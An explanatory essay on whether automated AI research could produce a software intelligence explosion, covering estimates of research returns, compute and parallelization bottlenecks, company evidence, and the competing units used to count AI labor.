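Suppose a company has automated all of its AI research and can't get more chips. If its automated researchers double the efficiency of their own software, the company can run twice as many of them. Progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency requires less than twice as much research as the last. If each requires more than twice as much, doublings take longer and longer, even though the workforce keeps growing.

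Economists often describe this with the equation

growth rate of *A* = θ × *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β.

*A* is software efficiency, *E* is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to more effort at a given moment, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ ÷ β is the returns to research, or *r*. When research effort doubles, efficiency eventually rises by a factor of 2^*r*, so it doubles if *r* is 1 and quadruples if *r* is 2. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort grows in proportion to efficiency, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1.

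The table assumes the simplest case, in which twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast (λ = 1). It also assumes that the first doubling takes one month. At Aschenbrenner's usual rate of half an OOM a year, that doubling would take about seven months.

| Returns to research (*r*) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a tenfold gain | Time to a 100,000-fold gain (5 OOMs) |
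|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 5 months | 33 years |
| 0.83 | 1.15 times | 4 months | 5 years |
| 1 | The same | 3 months | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 2 months | 3 months |

The returns, *r*, make little difference at first. A company that automates its research at this initial speed gets its first tenfold gain within about five months in every row. But making a decade of progress (5 OOMs) in a year requires *r* above 1, and at 0.7 it would take decades. When *r* is 2, the doublings shorten so fast that the equation reaches infinity in three and a half months. Real algorithms must have some maximum efficiency, so progress would stop before then.

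### Estimates of the returns

The best data on *r* comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts those improvements into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measures research effort by the number of tests of proposed changes, and estimates *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about one chance in eight that the true value is above 1. But each test uses a computer as well as somebody's idea, so this estimate doesn't measure what more ideas alone would achieve.

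Epoch AI also estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The median estimate was above 1 in all four fields, but the difference from 1 was never statistically significant. Each estimate uses a single average growth rate and the number of people who published on the subject. The vision data also measures the computing power needed to train a model, whereas the feedback loop depends on how many automated researchers the same chips can run. For the US economy as a whole, *r* is much lower, at about 0.25 to 0.32.

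Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, tried the calculation on OpenAI. From 2022 to 2025 its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. On a logarithmic scale these are growth rates of 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Chips account for about two-thirds of what an AI company spends on research, so they get two-thirds of the weight:

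*r* = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

The estimate of *r* is very close to the threshold, and the errors are large enough that the true value could be on either side. One source of error is that the calculation credits OpenAI's staff and chips with ideas that came from elsewhere. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to work on computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI has, so including it would reduce the measured growth in effort and raise *r*.

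Most of this work also measures research effort by the number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would achieve very little, and that nobody knows how many ordinary researchers it would take to match one who is twice as clever. If intelligence matters much more than numbers, the returns could be far higher than these estimates. But the intelligence of AI models has plausibly grown more slowly than their efficiency, which would make the returns lower.

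### Experiments need chips

The 0.96 figure applies to a company whose staff and chips grow together, but in a software explosion only the workforce grows. If chips have two-thirds of the weight, extra researchers count for a third as much, and *r* falls to about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill find that all of their estimates fall below 1 after this adjustment.

Other guesses make the explosion more plausible. Ho and Whitfill's weights imply that researchers with a tenth of the chips would make progress about 4.6 times more slowly. A different estimate, based partly on a poll of AI researchers, puts the slowdown at only 2.5 times. It also puts software efficiency growth at three- to fourfold a year, with labor growing 1.6-fold and hardware fourfold. With those numbers, the same calculation gives between 0.8 and 1.0. Whether the loop fades quickly or nearly sustains itself therefore depends on guesses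 that vary considerably among informed people.

Both calculations assume that more labor always helps at least a little. Erdil and Barnett calculated their fivefold ceiling from a stricter assumption, an elasticity of substitution between labor and chips of 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83. At that elasticity, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about thirtyfold. By the same formula, an elasticity of 0.9 would raise the ceiling to about 500-fold.

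A thirtyfold speedup, which would fit a decade of progress into four months, wouldn't last. Suppose the supply of chips is fixed and discoveries get harder at the rate that corresponds to an *r* of 1. The first tenfold gain in efficiency would take about three months. Because research effort would stay at its ceiling while ideas kept getting harder, the next tenfold gain would take more than two and a half years, and the one after that about 26 years.

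Defenders of the explosion reasonably reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for both experiments and automated researchers. If a discovery lets a company train the same model with half the computing power, its chips can run twice as many experiments at that size. Labor and experiments then grow together, so every improvement raises the limit on progress, and it hardly matters how well one can replace the other.

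The reply works only if companies can keep learning from experiments of the same size. In practice, they use better algorithms to train more capable models, then want to test new ideas at close to that level. Each efficiency gain therefore leads to more demanding models and more demanding tests, and the number of tests a company can run stays the same. The company could stop training bigger models and work only on efficiency, but its discoveries might not work at full size. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes University of Chicago research suggesting that this is a serious problem. Josephson reports that, roughly, the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and validate.

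Erdil and Barnett borrowed their elasticity from manufacturing. In 2025 researchers tried to estimate it for AI research itself, using the staff, wages and computing power of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in various years between 2014 and 2024. Their results conflict:

| Measure of computing power | Elasticity | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Total research computation | 2.58 | Extra researchers can easily make up for missing chips |
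| Number of experiments near the size of the newest models | −0.10 | Extra researchers add nothing without more experiments |

A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but −0.10 is within the margin of error of zero.

The results differ because computation got much cheaper relative to salaries, while experiments near the size of the newest models got more expensive as those models rapidly grew. Companies bought far more computation per researcher, as if they were replacing researchers with it. But they mostly kept paying for the large experiments rather than spending the money on people.

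The researchers trust the second result more, though it has a serious flaw. Their only figure for how a company divides its computing power between research and training came from OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. This nearly assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and without such changes the data can't show how companies respond to them. Neither result is much help in predicting the effect of AI researchers who are faster or cleverer than people, because no company in the data had any.

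### A million researchers with one problem

A million automated researchers at one AI company would all be trying to improve that company's AI, so some might make the same discoveries, and a repeated discovery adds almost nothing. A million automated accountants could avoid this duplication by each closing the books of a different company.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the usual models of AI takeoff ignore the consequences of these constraints. The models allow for some crowding, so doubling the number of researchers needn't double the pace of progress, but they still let progress become arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. His counterexample is a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers join the team, with today's tools, the factory won't be twice as productive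 ten minutes later. The engineers have to find improvements, make them and test them, and probably repeat that cycle several times.

Many AI experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, so they can't all run at once. If each round of experiments takes ten days, a company gets about 36 rounds a year, whether it has a thousand agents or a million. More agents can try more ideas in each round. Suppose each agent tries one idea, the gains follow a bell curve centered on zero, and the company keeps only the best idea from each round. On average, the gain from the best of a million ideas is only about 50 percent larger than the gain from the best of a thousand. The company could do better by combining several good ideas, but it would then have to find out which ones work together.

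Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean anything that lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as faster chips, better simulators, or the tools Anthropic has built to coordinate teams of agents. In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for dividing it up. If that technology improves at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual result holds and *r* alone determines whether there is an explosion. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate forever. In this model, an *r* above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a software explosion.

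Automated researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know and share code and experiment logs instantly, without the months of onboarding human hires need. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies with the same training tend to have the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make their AI researchers more varied than any human team, although today's are much less varied.

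He doesn't claim that any of this will prevent an explosion, or even delay one. Other advantages, such as AI researchers getting smarter, don't depend on having more of them. His objection is strongest against forecasts that calculate the number of workers directly from the number of chips, and the speed of progress directly from the number of workers.

### The slowest step

A critic of AI 2027 made a related objection using a hypothetical in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1 percent of the work. Suppose AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and somewhat better at another 40, but can't help with the last 10. Those 10 make up at least 1 percent of the work, so research could go at most 100 times as fast, well below the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 in AI 2027's forecast.

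Defenders of the scenario answered that such an AI wouldn't count as one of its superhuman researchers. By definition, a superhuman researcher does everything the best human researcher does, 30 times as fast, so it can't be useless at anything important. Even if it were only as skilled as people at the last ten activities, it would do them 30 times as fast, which raises the ceiling on the overall speedup from 100 to 3,000.

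The reply succeeds on its own terms, but it also moves the disagreement to an earlier point in the forecast, because an AI has to be good at many things before it meets the definition. The critic agreed that this was most of the dispute, and thought human researchers could take longer than the forecast's range of 1.5 to 10 years to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that meets the definition.

The speedup depends partly on what counts as AI research. Making a better model also involves collecting and cleaning data, hiring people to check it, maintaining a large training system, and testing the result for safety. An AI that could do all of this would have many of the skills of a general remote worker. One defender expects the superhuman researcher to arrive at about the same time as an AI that can do any remote job that doesn't require sight. If that is right, the milestones that AI 2027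 treats separately would arrive almost together, as Aschenbrenner assumed. An AI company would then have little time to use automated researchers before it also had AI that could do other remote jobs, such as accounting.

The definitions of earlier milestones, such as the superhuman coder, do not rule out bottlenecks in the rest of research. If a superhuman coder sped up only coding, by a factor of 100, research would become five times as fast only if coding were about 80 percent of the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland reach their multiplier of 5 by also counting other benefits. For example, a company that never had to wait for code could use its chips for the most important experiments, instead of running a less important one while another team was still programming.

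### Evidence from inside the companies

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a workshop where experts disagreed about how quickly research would be automated and how much difference that would make. They did agree that a dramatic acceleration was possible and worth preparing for.

The best evidence since then is the gap between two figures for Anthropic. METR estimated that AI alone sped up progress there about 1.7 times, while staff reported a 12-fold gain in productivity. If both figures are right, the bottlenecks are already severe. Assuming labor and chips are equally important, getting 1.7 times the progress from 12 times the labor implies an elasticity of substitution of only about 0.45. At that elasticity, even unlimited labor would speed up progress less than 1.8 times, so Anthropic would already have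 nearly all the speedup it could get without more chips.

The staff more likely overestimated how much AI helps them. At Forethought's elasticity of 0.83, tripling the labor would be enough to explain METR's figure, with a lot of room for further gains. Both readings fit METR's estimate, and its wide range makes them even harder to tell apart.

People also still supply much of the judgment. When Epoch AI and Anthropic had agents do research alone, people chose the problems, and the agents did well only at Anthropic. Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that agents' tasks are lengthening slowly, which is further evidence against a research loop that already runs without people. The 2026 evidence shows that AI can speed up research a good deal while people remain in charge. It doesn't yet give a value for *r*, which describes what happens after people hand over the rest of the work.

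### Telling a surge from an explosion

A doubling in the pace of research can't show whether an explosion has begun, because it would happen whether returns were above or below 1. The two cases would differ only afterward, and only slightly at first.

A company that has automated all of its research and keeps its stock of chips fixed might take four months to double its software efficiency for the first time. The second doubling would then take 3.6 months if *r* is 1.2, or 4.6 months if *r* is 0.83, as in chess. An error of a month in dating either doubling would hide the difference. The difference would be obvious by the sixth doubling, which would take about two months in the first case and eight in the second, but by then more than a year would have passed and software would be 32 times as efficient as at the start.

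Real companies also keep buying chips, which can make progress accelerate even when the software loop is too weak to do so on its own. Evaluators would have to subtract the effect of the new chips, but estimates of how much chips matter differ widely. They would also need to distinguish gains from better AI from gains from giving researchers more of the existing AI. A company can go from 1 million agents to 2 million by taking chips away from its customers, but it can't keep doing that.

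Experiments could give an earlier answer. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing which algorithms still work when moved from small training runs to large ones. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and the same amount of time to work on it. One such problem is making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, cheaper to train. The results would show how many agents can work on the problem before extra ones mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that number rises with better coordination tools.

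Outsiders can afford to run these tests on a small model, but Josephson's finding suggests that the most valuable discoveries may not show up at that size. Only a few companies have the computing power to test at full size, which takes as much as a frontier training run. A company could give one group of researchers its newest model and another group the previous one, with equal numbers of chips, and measure how much each group improved the next model's efficiency. If the newest model's advantage grew from one generation to the next, without extra chips or people, improvements in AI would be starting to speed up further improvements.

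## The competing units in which AI labor is stated

OpenAI measures its research agents in eight-hour days, METR rates models by the length of task they can finish, and Anthropic's chief executive writes about a "country of geniuses". All three try to express how much work AI can do, but in different units, so the same agents can look like a huge workforce in one and an extra assistant in another.

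### Workers, geniuses and interns

Aschenbrenner's unit is a whole employee, so an AI counts as one only if it can hold the job. *Situational Awareness* first uses the phrase "drop-in remote worker replacements" in *From GPT-4 to AGI*. Epoch AI's "digital workers" instead measure output on tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI could therefore count 7 million digital workers at OpenAI in October 2025, when no AI would have met Aschenbrenner's standard.

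In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei coined the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" for millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Each copy could use a computer in every way a person can and work alone for weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, "in the way a smart employee would". Each copy would therefore also be a drop-in remote worker, but an AI could replace an accountant long before it met Amodei's definition.

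In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagined a population of 50 million geniuses taking ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. Counting speed as extra people makes that 500 million geniuses. But this multiplication only works if thinking is what limits the job, and his first essay gives several reasons to doubt this. Cells grow at their own pace, clinical trials have legal requirements, and particle physicists can't choose between their theories without more data. Amodei suggested asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task, which a count of geniuses doesn't measure.

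OpenAI prefers to state AI labor in job titles. Its "research intern" of September 2026 does well-defined tasks under human direction, while a human intern has to handle whatever comes up. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published them itself. When a reporter from The Information, a technology news site, asked Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, about the goal, he said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. His preference is a simpler test, and he knows the work, but he also works for the company selling the model. Companies hire interns partly to find future researchers, so an AI could be better at most tasks without serving that purpose.

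Anthropic has also used the size of an organisation as a unit. In one of its scenarios, which The Next Web describes, people still set the direction of research and companies of 100 people do the work of 100,000. If the remaining human work strictly limited output, this thousandfold gain would require AI to do 99.9 percent of the work, which is nearly full automation.

### Agents that join the workforce

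Software companies such as Salesforce sell agents as "digital labor". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the CES trade show in January 2025 that "AI agents are the new digital workforce" and predicted a multitrillion-dollar industry, according to Fortune (2025). He gave no date, so the prediction can't be shown wrong yet. Anthropic's annualized revenue of $81 billion in November 2026 is about 4 percent of $2 trillion, the low end of "multitrillion".

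*Reflections*, a blog post from the same month by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is easier to check. Altman thought agents might first "join the workforce" that year and make a real difference to how much companies produce. He was right about programming, although perhaps a year early. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows AI closely, describes 2026 as the year when programming with agents took off at OpenAI and almost everywhere else. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code.

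The prediction was premature for most other work. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, in The Decoder, covers an Anthropic study of millions of interactions with agents. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface, and other industries had barely started using agents. A survey by Anthropic, which sells the agents, was more favourable. It found that 57 percent of organisations used agents for multi-stage work, but only 16 percent used them for processes that cross several teams, as the accountant's month-end does. In October 2025 the best agent completed one freelance project in 40.

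Early in 2025, OpenAI was also reportedly planning to charge for agents by the month, roughly as an employer pays a salary. TweakTown's *OpenAI's AI agent workforce is coming*, which relays The Information's reporting, gives monthly prices of $2,000 to $20,000, with a software developer agent at up to $10,000 and a PhD-level research agent at $20,000. SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, had committed to spend up to $3 billion on OpenAI's agents that year. TweakTown cautioned that the prices might change and that it was unclear when the agents would go on sale.

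Spending has since reached this scale, but it depends on how many tokens employees use, and those employees keep their jobs. OpenAI's median researcher now uses more than $600 worth of AI a day, or about $13,000 in a month of 21 working days. Apple allows some engineers $300 a day, or $6,300 a month.

A monthly price is useful for budgeting, but the buyer can't tell from it how much work they will get. An agent that costs $20,000 a month and runs day and night costs about $27 an hour. If its employer can find only 160 hours of work for it a month, the cost is $125 an hour, and neither figure accounts for discarded work.

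### Hours and tasks

Agent-hours are easy to record, which is probably why OpenAI reports them, but a faster agent does the same work in fewer hours. On one test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task where GPT-5.6 Sol needed 75. A company that switched from Sol to Astra for the same tasks would report about half as many agent-hours, which would look like a cut in its workforce. Time horizons avoid this problem because they use the time a person would need, but they measure the length of task one agent can finish, not the number of agents.

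Forecasters who use task share have to decide when AI counts as able to do a task. Anthropic estimates the share of each occupation that Claude can do by weighting each task Claude covers by its importance to the job and by Claude's success rate. If Claude covered tasks that make up 60 percent of an accountant's job, by importance, and succeeded 70 percent of the time, its share would be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 percent. Claude scores well in data entry and database design by this method. It does worse on tasks that take people longer, so an occupation made of a few long tasks would score lower than one made of many short ones.

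The employer still couldn't cut the accountant's hours by 42 percent, because someone, probably the accountant, would have to find the 30 percent of attempts that failed. Anthropic also finds that coding agents produce more good work for people who understand the subject. The same agent is therefore worth more when she uses it than when the sales manager does, and counting each agent as a fixed number of workers can't show this difference.

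### One researcher's agents in several units

OpenAI's research agents are a good test of how much the unit matters, because the company has published running time, spending and how often people step in. The table describes the agents of a typical OpenAI researcher in August 2026.

| Unit | Amount |
|---|---|
| Concurrent agents | 3 during an eight-hour day, or 1 around the clock |
| Worker-equivalents at 240,000 tokens a workday | 42 |
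| Worker-equivalents at 8 million tokens a workday | 1.25 |
| Time horizon, by OpenAI's description | A few days |
| Time horizon at 50 percent success, with no human help | Less than 8 hours |
| Cost of a completed six-hour task | About $290, plus the researcher's time |

The number of agents comes from OpenAI's figure of 3.1 eight-hour days of running time, or about 25 hours, for each day of human work. The worker-equivalents come from spending. Apple's $300 buys about 5 million output tokens, so $600 should buy about 10 million. The two rules for converting tokens to worker-equivalents are Epoch AI's conversion from thinking speed and the high end of its conversion from METR's tasks. These estimates are rough because the 3.1 days are an average, the $600 is a median, and the two companies may use different models.

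The horizon of a few days comes from OpenAI's definition of its intern. But people stepped in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so even if none failed, agents finished fewer than half of all such tasks unaided. The horizon for unaided work must therefore be below eight hours. This is a harsh reading, because some of the agents would have succeeded without help, and the six months of data include older models.

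Estimating the cost per completed task also requires assuming that an agent takes as long as a person would and that half of its attempts succeed. In 25 hours, the agents would then try about four six-hour tasks and complete two for a total of $600, or $300 each. A software engineer paid $50 to $100 an hour would cost $300 to $600 per task. If the agents needed only one hour per attempt, their cost would fall to about $50 per completed task.

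If OpenAI had 2,000 such researchers, one conversion rule would give them 83,000 additional workers and the other would give them 2,500. With 83,000, OpenAI would be unlike any research organisation that has existed. With 2,500, each researcher would have a little more than one AI helper, which would cost about as much per finished task as a cheap engineer and often need human help. eWeek's description, in which people decide what needs doing and agents do limited pieces of it in parallel, fits the smaller figure better.

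### Why people count in workers

Someone who counts AI in workers can multiply the number by a wage. At $50 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, OpenAI's 7 million digital workers would have earned $700 billion annually. But Erdil estimated that the AI industry was earning only about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent in early 2025. At that rate, OpenAI's 1.1 million H100-equivalents would have brought in $11 billion, or about $1,600 per digital worker. The difference could mean that revenue still had room to grow, that the agents did much less than a worker's job, or that competition had pushed their price far below a wage.

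People who sell or finance AI have a financial reason to prefer the first reading. Nvidia makes the chips that a digital workforce would run on. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, said that agents able to work on long tasks are "functionally AGI" and that 2026 would be their year. Anthropic's prospectus compares its market with $40 trillion of knowledge work. The company's finding that coding agents don't substitute for expertise is also commercially convenient, because experts often decide whether to buy the agents.

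Human comparisons also suit people who want to warn the public. Amodei used his country of geniuses in 2024 to describe cures and prosperity, and in 2026 he asked readers to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when 50 million geniuses appear somewhere in the world. Most readers can understand that adviser's worry more easily than they can work out what a trillion tokens a day might do to a government. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wrote the 2026 essay to jar people and provoke a debate, and Amodei says much the same in it. He concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because AI geniuses might be completely obedient or have motives no human has.

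One company can have both interests. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that OpenAI published its account of AI speeding up its research over the same holiday weekend on which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Neither interest makes a number wrong, but both are reasons to ask for the conversion rule before being impressed by the number.

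Whole workers have several advantages as a unit. Employers already know what an accountant is supposed to deliver. An AI is much less likely to do an accountant's whole job by accident than to pass a benchmark of separate tasks that way, and outsiders can easily understand a failure. Economists also have a good reason to count labor. Epoch AI points out that companies can double their chips in a year but nobody can double the human population that fast, so an AI that fully replaced workers would remove one of the main limits on growth.

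Even then, the significance of 7 million digital workers depends on the workforce they are compared with. Epoch AI notes that the world's working population is at least a hundred times larger, so 7 million digital workers couldn't cause explosive growth even if each could fully replace a person. But the leading AI companies employ only about 10,000 people altogether, and 7 million full replacements working on AI research would outnumber them 700 to one.

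### Choosing a unit for the question

Dated predictions are easiest to check when the unit matches the claim. Amodei describes "powerful AI" in terms of geniuses, so high revenue or a large number of agents wouldn't settle whether it has arrived. In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026. That looks too early because agents still fail ordinary office tasks, but he presented it as the early end of a range. In January 2026 he gave it a decent chance of arriving within one to two years, so that forecast remains open until January 2028.

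| Question | Unit | What else the answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Can an employer leave a post empty? | Whole workers | Months of results under normal supervision |
| How much labor could a stock of chips supply? | Worker-equivalents | The conversion rule and the success rate |
| What might a very capable AI population do? | Geniuses | The limits that intelligence can't remove |
| Has a company reached its own research goal? | Job title | An outside judge and a full job description |
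| What will a subscription cost? | Agents priced by the month | The amount of acceptable work it buys |
| How heavily does a company use agents? | Agent-hours | The agents' speed and how much of their work people keep |
| How long a project can one agent finish? | Time horizon | The success rate, the kind of task and any human help |
| How much of an occupation could change? | Task share | How its tasks depend on one another |
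| What will customers pay for? | Revenue | Changes in price and the cost of computing power |

The most direct measure of takeoff is how much faster AI research is going, and none of these units measures that. METR could estimate that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7 without deciding how many workers Claude was equivalent to.
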